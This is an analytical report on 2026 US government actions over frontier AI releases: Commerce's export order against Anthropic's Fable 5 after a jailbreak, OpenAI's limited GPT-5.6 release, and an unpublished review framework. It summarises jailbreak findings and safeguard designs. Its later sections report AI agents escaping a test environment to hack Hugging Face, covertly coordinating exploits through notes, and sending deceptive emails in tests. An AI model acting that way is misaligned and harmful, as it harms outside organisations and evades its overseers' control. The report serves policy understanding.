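The first court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes litigation software. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also had employees in Canada. Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

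Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims authority over something of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the Supreme Court relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that a separate emergency-powers law protects from government bans. That argument is weaker if Commerce relied only on the export statute, which has no such exception.

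Legion had to frame its case around legal authority because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. In that review, a judge asks whether the agency had adequate reasons and considered the evidence. Someone challenging an export order generally has to show instead that the agency went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution. A court might therefore strike down a letter like Lutnick's on the ground that remote access is not an export, but it would have much less scope to do so on the ground that the jailbreak was trivial.

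Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to vacate. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, and a company challenging a second order would have to argue that question from the start.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said, in an account quoted by Rozenshtein, that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were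 "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that if officials applied the same standard to every frontier developer, none could release a new model.

On June 30, Anthropic confirmed that the report came from Amazon. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Sacks may have had this in mind when he spoke of a cyber weapon. But Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable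 5.

If those results are right, the marginal risk of what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 was close to zero. The results don't fully address the government's possible concern, though, because Anthropic tested only what the researchers had obtained, and an official might fear what a hostile expert could obtain with the same method, a harder target and more time. The underlying model is better at exploiting software than nearly all human experts. Success at an easy task can't show whether a jailbreak has unlocked that ability, because a much weaker model could succeed too.

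Anthropic replied that the method reached only the outer edge of its safeguards and produced only routine defensive work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. A user can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Trying the same method on tasks that only the underlying model can do would test Anthropic's claim, but neither side has published such a test.

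Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. More than 80 executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Some signatories were not fully independent. Nvidia, for example, had been using Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme. The best outside assessment available comes from experts who had seen the report, and the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS News that many of them thought the government had overreacted.

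At the July hearing, Kessler defended the order as based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or its concern may have been the underlying model. CAISI's assessment would resolve this, but it is not public.

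There may have been a second concern. Semafor reported that US officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecoms company. That would explain why Lutnick's letter was about diversion to foreign intelligence services, which has little to do with a jailbreak. It would also explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was protected mainly by limits on who could use it. But the reported concern, even if real, would justify removing a partner more readily than cutting off every foreigner.

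The public evidence for the main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Who made it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Both sides | Anthropic confirmed it, but Amazon's report is unpublished |
| Other models could do the same things | Anthropic | A list of the models it tested, and support from experts who saw the report |
| The jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable | Sacks | One exploit demonstration, which Anthropic says other models matched |
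| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks | Similar remarks by an unnamed official, but no record of the talks |
| Foreign military intelligence might get the models | Lutnick | The models' known hacking ability, but no published evidence of diversion |
| Officials approved Fable 5 before release | A person close to Anthropic | Anthropic's statement that officials took part in testing, which is not the same as approval |
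| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | No published CAISI results |

Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced is better supported. Anthropic named the models it had compared, which gives others something to check, and people outside the company who had read the report agreed with the company. Outsiders have only the word of people on one side about whether Anthropic brushed officials off in the hours before the letter.

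None of the missing evidence is known to be classified. Amazon's report is a company document, and it is reasonable to withhold the details of the jailbreak. CAISI's role is to do unclassified work, so its assessment is probably unclassified but withheld. Commerce might have classified intelligence about foreign attempts to get the models, but no official has said so publicly.

### What changed before the controls ended

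Anthropic made one publicly known technical change. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

That 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in every developer's models. A patch for a single jailbreak should not have satisfied officials if they feared jailbreaks in general. Requesting a patch might have been enough from the start if they feared only this one. Sacks says they did request one and Anthropic refused.

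Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to lend its staff to help with testing. It would tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this expanded existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years.

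Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind in June, which helps explain why the two sides disagreed so badly about the same report.

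Officials never explained which of these changes mattered. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. When he announced the withdrawal, he referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, and Fox Business reported the same after the withdrawal. The commitments to cooperate may have mattered as much as the classifier. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary process.

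### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected that the order was punishment, because the administration had already tried to punish Anthropic that year. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the facts of that earlier dispute unusually well.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic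 as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and he called the company "radical left" and "woke".

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply-chain statute. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. The government was expected to fight the ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

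Anthropic lost a second case. The Pentagon had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a different law, the Supply Chain Security Act, which a Yale Journal on Regulation commentary describes as rarely used. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's finding at all. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that on September 25 a divided panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude. So the courts do not agree that the whole dispute was a pretext. An appeal in Legion's case would have gone to the same court.

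Some of what happened in June fits the retaliation theory. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Personal hostility also seems to have affected the negotiations, since people familiar with them told Bloomberg that the talks went more smoothly because Amodei stayed in the background.

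Other facts count against this explanation. The order came from Commerce, and it followed a technical report from one of Anthropic's own investors. Officials met the company almost every day and lifted the controls in under three weeks, while Trump had intended the February ban to be permanent. Sacks said the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and that the problem "should be easily resolved". OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

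Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and some think it brought the order on itself. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps likening its product to a weapon should expect some government to believe it. The warnings explain reasonably well why officials were nervous, but they do little to justify the order, because they were about Mythos with its safeguards off and don't show that Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

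Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He noted that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems and lost access overnight. In August a group of senators wrote to senior officials to complain of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" (US Senate, 2026).

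Alarm and distrust probably both contributed to the order. Amazon's report seems to have truly alarmed officials, and many of them disliked and distrusted Anthropic. That could have made them quicker to use the harshest tool available and slower to accept the company's reassurances, even if nobody set out to punish it. Judge Lin could go further in the Pentagon case because the government had to give the court its file, which was nearly empty. Legion's suit might have forced Commerce to produce its own reasons, but Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after the suit began.

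## The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 organisations. The White House had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI opened the models to the public 13 days later. No agency published an order or an explanation, and most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's documents and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

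### What OpenAI announced

*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the release. It covers three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI says it showed government officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. At the officials' request, it started with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

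In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It had agreed to the process because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

Other accounts give officials a larger role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Hiru News. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* also reports that officials approved the partners individually. Individual approval gives officials a veto, which they would not have if OpenAI had only shared a list of names with the government. OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes, and nobody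 has published the criteria for choosing them.

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

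The request also went further than Executive Order 14409. The order does not provide for any review after trusted partners get a model, but officials kept testing GPT-5.6 after the partners had access. OpenAI executives said the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

### Hacking ability

OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model rated High can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit security flaws that matter in real operations.

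OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company ruled out the Critical level. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and let it search for flaws for days along many lines at once. To succeed, Sol had to produce evidence that the testers' own tools could confirm, and a crash alone did not count. Sol found credible flaws and built some components of an attack, but never a complete working attack. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI acknowledges that such tests set only a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools or more time might bring out more.

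Two outside testers, Irregular and AISI, compared Sol with GPT-5.5, which was already public. Irregular's results appeared in June and AISI's in July, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level isolated challenges | AISI | 85% | 95% |
| The Last Ones, full network takeover | AISI | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life, reached step 21 of 23 | AISI | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
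| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios | Irregular | About 25% | 28% |
| FrontierCyber, unknown flaws in current products | Irregular | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

Sol's large jump on The Last Ones puts it level with the newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits while using about a third as much text. Irregular found a smaller advance, judging Sol's offensive skills equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the previously unknown flaws that Sol discovered.

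The case for holding back Luna was much weaker. It scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, so releasing it probably would have added almost no cyber risk. It isn't clear whether officials asked OpenAI to limit all three models or OpenAI chose to launch them together.

Later evidence partly supports the caution about Sol. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI said in August that its researchers had used a variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox. The result doesn't contradict the June rating, because experts were guiding the model, but skilled attackers would also guide a model this way.

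### Biological ability

OpenAI also rated the three models High for biological and chemical risk, meaning they might meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It called the rating a precaution. At least one model exceeded the company's warning level on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, though OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, Sol scored 55.5%, while human virologists averaged 22.1%. None of the models exceeded the warning level on any of the three tests for the higher Critical rating, which concern the design of new biological agents.

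SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with its biological content filters off. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. It also found important limits in the model's judgement. Reporting on the government's request focused on hacking, so these findings may have played little part in the request.

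### How well the safeguards held

OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests and added several layers of safeguards around them. In Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while another check determines whether to block it. For all three models, a fast classifier also flags conversations about hacking or biology and passes them to a second model, which blocks answers that break the rules. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems.

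OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that barely reduced Sol's hacking ability when the safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, it succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes.

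AISI's testers had more success, finding universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the July release, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability. The testers had help a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor. OpenAI worked to block each reported method, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

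This makes the treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. Commerce restricted Fable 5 after researchers found what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, but officials raised no public objection when OpenAI released a model whose cyber safeguards British testers had repeatedly broken. Officials might have thought Anthropic's underlying model was more dangerous once jailbroken. They may also have become less worried by July, since they had just lifted the controls on Fable 5.

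### What officials said

No official appears to have publicly named a specific danger from GPT-5.6. Asked about the request, a White House official told CNN only that the administration was working with AI labs on "addressing the challenges of scaling this technology".

Unnamed sources gave the fuller explanations. One told CNN that the reason was the model's "advanced capabilities", according to Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Another told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model. These reasons are plausible, but they could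 apply to almost any new frontier model.

The comparison with Mythos also raises the question of whether officials treated similar models consistently. On June 22, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security companies and researchers, with no reported restriction. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Sol scored 83.6% in OpenAI's own run. Officials gave no reasons for treating GPT-5.5-Cyber differently, though they could have had good ones, since reproducing a known flaw is easier than carrying out an attack and the model had a narrower audience.

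### Wide release on July 9

OpenAI released all three models on July 9 through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for software developers. Users on most paid ChatGPT plans got Sol, and free users got Terra in some products, according to Techopedia. OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cyber and biological help for users it had vetted. It also said it was taking further steps to restrict "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions". This resembles the concern about foreign diversion in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that officials asked for the restrictions.

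Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI had done more testing in the meantime and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. CAISI has not published its results, and no official has said that the tests led to any change in the models.

At the July release, OpenAI described its cyber safeguards as more conservative, saying that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, a comparison that didn't include the June preview. On OpenAI's set of difficult cyber cases, the monitoring system caught 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. These figures don't show an improvement during the review, though a stricter setting might still have blocked more in everyday use.

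The White House denied that it had cleared the release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' earlier report that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. Tom's Hardware relays a stronger version, in which Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. The official's statement may be legally correct but poorly reflect how the conversation sounded to OpenAI.

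### A request compared with an order

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter under export-control law | Private discussions with officials |
| Government text in public | A leaked letter | None |
| Danger named by an official | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | None specific to the model |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
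| Effect on users | Everyone lost two released models | Most people waited for new models |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |

Because Lutnick's letter was an order, Anthropic's customer Legion could ask a court to vacate it, although export law limited its arguments. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had a much harder case, because the government could say it had only made a request and OpenAI could say it had no duty to sell an unreleased model. A plaintiff might argue that officials had coerced OpenAI, but would need evidence of private conversations to prove it. OpenAI had the best access to that evidence, but it had the least reason to sue because it wanted a quick release.

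Less information is also public. Lutnick's letter cited a legal basis, which lawyers could check against the regulations once reporters obtained the letter. For GPT-5.6, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's announcement, which mixes the government's reasons with the company's. It attributes the limited preview to the government's request but also describes a "phased release" as OpenAI's own response to uncertainty about the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how cautious OpenAI would have been without the request.

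OpenAI had several reasons to agree. It had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, and Commerce could have sent it a similar letter. But fear of such a letter can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. Cooperation also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the rules for later models. The delay may also have hurt it less than usual, since Fable 5 was offline until July 1.

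### Cooperation or licensing?

The limited release can be defended as the right way for a government to handle a model it doesn't yet understand. Nobody lost a tool they relied on, foreign staff could keep working, and OpenAI could answer technical questions directly. Companies often release models in stages. If CAISI had found a serious problem, OpenAI could have fixed it before millions of people had access. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

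On a hostile reading, officials ran a licensing system while denying that one existed. By Altman's account, they approved customers one at a time. They published no criteria, set no deadline and offered no appeal, though a licensing law would normally provide at least some of these. Early access is also commercially valuable, so a secret list of approved customers makes favouritism possible. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes growing confusion in the industry over the government's wish to review models before release.

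Both readings are partly right, because they concern different things. The request did much less damage than the shutdown of Fable 5, and a two-week delay was reasonable if officials had a real concern about Sol. But the short delay doesn't show that they did, since the process would have looked the same to outsiders if they hadn't. The process also suited a company with the money and staff to negotiate in Washington. A smaller developer might find that much harder, and without published criteria it could not know whether it needed to negotiate at all.

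## The unpublished review framework of August 2026

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, companies had no published rules on which models the government wanted to see or how long reviews would take. June's executive order called for a framework by August 1 that was supposed to supply them. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that the framework's main purpose was to set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and to clarify who could have access to them. The White House says it finished the framework on time, but it has not published it. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people familiar with an August 4 meeting between officials and AI companies.

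### What officials have confirmed

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. When asked about publishing the framework, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

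The government has since disclosed a little more in response to a lawsuit seeking the document. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), in which the small news site Bot Mutiny summarizes the government's index of withheld records, describes a seven-page file titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government withheld the file partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

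The framework is seven pages long. The order required it to cover how developers find out whether a model qualifies, who gets early access, and what rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to the government's copy. That doesn't leave much room for detail, so some of what outsiders assume is secret may never have been written down, at least in this document.

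The National Cyber Director's office hosted the August 4 meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. It was not clear to everyone that the framework's text was final. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the companies as reviewing "the current draft".

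### What people at the meeting described

Axios published the fullest account of the framework's contents, citing several people briefed on the meeting. Nolan (2026) added details from one more source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The table separates what officials have put on the record from what leaked and what reporters inferred.

| Point | Status | Basis |
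|---|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary | Official | Executive order |
| The government may have a model for up to 30 days | Official | Executive order, repeated in the leaks |
| The test of cyber ability is classified | Official | Executive order |
| The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks | Leaked | Axios |
| It defines neither of those terms clearly | Leaked | Axios and Nolan |
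| It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release | Leaked | Axios |
| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Leaked | Axios |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Leaked | Axios |
| Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release | Leaked | Axios |
| A developer's own staff lose some access during the review | Inferred | Nolan |

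The leaked accounts match on the main points, but they all come from the same meeting. Nobody outside the process has been able to compare them with the framework's text.

The leaked definition differs slightly from the order's, which defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities alone. The leaked phrase "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, so the framework may be broader in that respect, but it is narrower because it leaves out open models. Officials may have kept the wording vague because the classified benchmark contains the actual threshold. If so, the vagueness would matter less to a company that can learn its model's result, but the public still couldn't tell which models qualify.

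The last row of the table depends on an ambiguous sentence in Axios, which reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review without specifying whose employees. The sentence seems more likely to mean government employees, because the order calls for rules on insider risk while the government has a model, and such rules would be expected to include the reported access limits and detailed logs. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's staff, which would be a substantial demand, since AI companies use their newest models for their own work.

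### A model's path through the review

An American company that has nearly finished a strong closed model must first find out whether the framework covers the model. The threshold is classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios. A company that hasn't been told the threshold can't work out from the term "state-of-the-art" whether its model qualifies. It could ask officials, but it isn't clear whether they would say how far the model was above or below the threshold.

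If the model qualifies, the company hands over a nearly final version. Test results from an earlier version might not apply to the one customers get. But testing a nearly final version means officials find any serious problem late, when the company has the least time to fix it. The public doesn't know which tests officials run, whether a revised model starts a new 30-day period, or how long reviews take in practice.

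The consequences of a bad result are also unknown. Officials might ask for a patch, more time or a narrower launch. A company that disagreed would have no known route of appeal, and if it released the model anyway, Commerce could impose a licence requirement, as it did on Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in 高's article that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model poses a national-security risk. Companies in the process may not know much more than the public. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

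It also isn't clear who would make the decision. No single office is in charge, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick are reportedly leading the work jointly. Several agencies can bring more expertise to a review than one, and one agency might challenge another's mistaken objection. But a company could also receive conflicting demands, with no obvious person to settle them.

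The list of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them are secret. It is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and that Britain did not respond to several requests. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

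That last question matters to the public as well as to diplomats. Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of the most informative test results on American models, including its repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before the July release. If the framework prevented or delayed British testing, outsiders would lose this evidence, and the US government has shown little interest in replacing it.

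### Harm before a release

The framework covers models that are about to be released, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models over five days starting on July 9, according to the Daily Signal.

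At least one of the models involved was unreleased. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May. AI agents working on security tests had struggled with their tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, they used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up work.

A 30-day review of a nearly final model would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in. The agents had started coordinating two months earlier, and the framework reportedly discourages developers from submitting early versions. The hacking began on July 9, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after about two weeks of government scrutiny. Careful checks on that release gave officials little protection against what was happening in OpenAI's internal tests.

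Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times, according to Forlini. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, blamed a configuration mistake that had given the model internet access, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

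Government testing can also cause harm. Nolan reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the software site GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it began building new network controls. American reviewers who want to measure a model's full ability will also need to remove its safeguards, so the reported rules on secure storage and logging are sensible. It is not known whether those rules also limit internet access.

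Release reviews are still useful after these incidents, since a model that can break into companies from a test environment could do much more harm with millions of users. But the incidents suggest that governments also need some visibility into what happens inside companies months before a release. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal use, according to the institute. If Nolan is right that a review also limits use by the developer's own staff, the framework would reduce internal use for up to 30 days, but not in the months before the review.

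### Leaving out open models

Excluding open models is the most consequential choice in the leaked text. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so a check beforehand matters most for the models the framework leaves out. The exclusion also creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away their best product for that reason alone, but the framework gives a company already planning an open release no reason to let officials examine the model first.

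No official has publicly explained the exclusion. One practical argument for it is that the review seems to assume staged access, in which officials see a model first, then trusted partners, then the public, and the company can change the product at each stage. Once weights are public, officials can't choose who gets the model. But they could still test it before the weights are released and ask the developer to delay.

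The exclusion also reflects a long argument about competition. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to a coalition that opposes early restrictions on open models. They argue that open models increase competition and help people defend computer systems, while restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers, according to 高. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before the August meeting. Nvidia had a clear interest in the outcome because it develops open models and sells the chips they run on. The timing suggests that Huang's views may have mattered, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed the text.

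Officials may also have thought that reviewing open models would achieve little. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which are unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the US government for a month. Reviewing only American open models would slow the weaker competitors and leave the leaders alone. That argument was reasonable in August, but it would become much weaker if an American company prepared to publish the weights of a model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5. A Chinese open model had matched Mythos 5 in some British tests by November, so an American equivalent may follow soon.

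Not all open developers regard the exemption as a benefit. Companies working with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A bank choosing between two AI systems might well pick the one that federal officials had tested, even if the test covered only hacking and the bank never saw the result.

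The exemption for open models may not last. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to them, according to the Daily Signal. Axios reports that the text does not restrict open models "once they've been released", which would still let officials add a review before release.

### Releases since August

It is hard to tell whether the framework has delayed, blocked or changed any release. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House has not published a list of participants. In October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage of models as an open question.

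The best evidence that officials have used it is the index of withheld records. Bot Mutiny reports that the index lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, identifying trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, so some of the messages probably concern that model. One is a Commerce Department letter, which may be Lutnick's June 26 letter listing the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 again.

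The September message is more informative because it dates from nearly seven weeks after the framework. Officials were evidently still approving individual partners, and at least one model had probably reached the stage of limited outside access. The index doesn't name the model, and nothing public connects the message to OpenAI's Astra. Astra would be an obvious candidate, though, because OpenAI said in September that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

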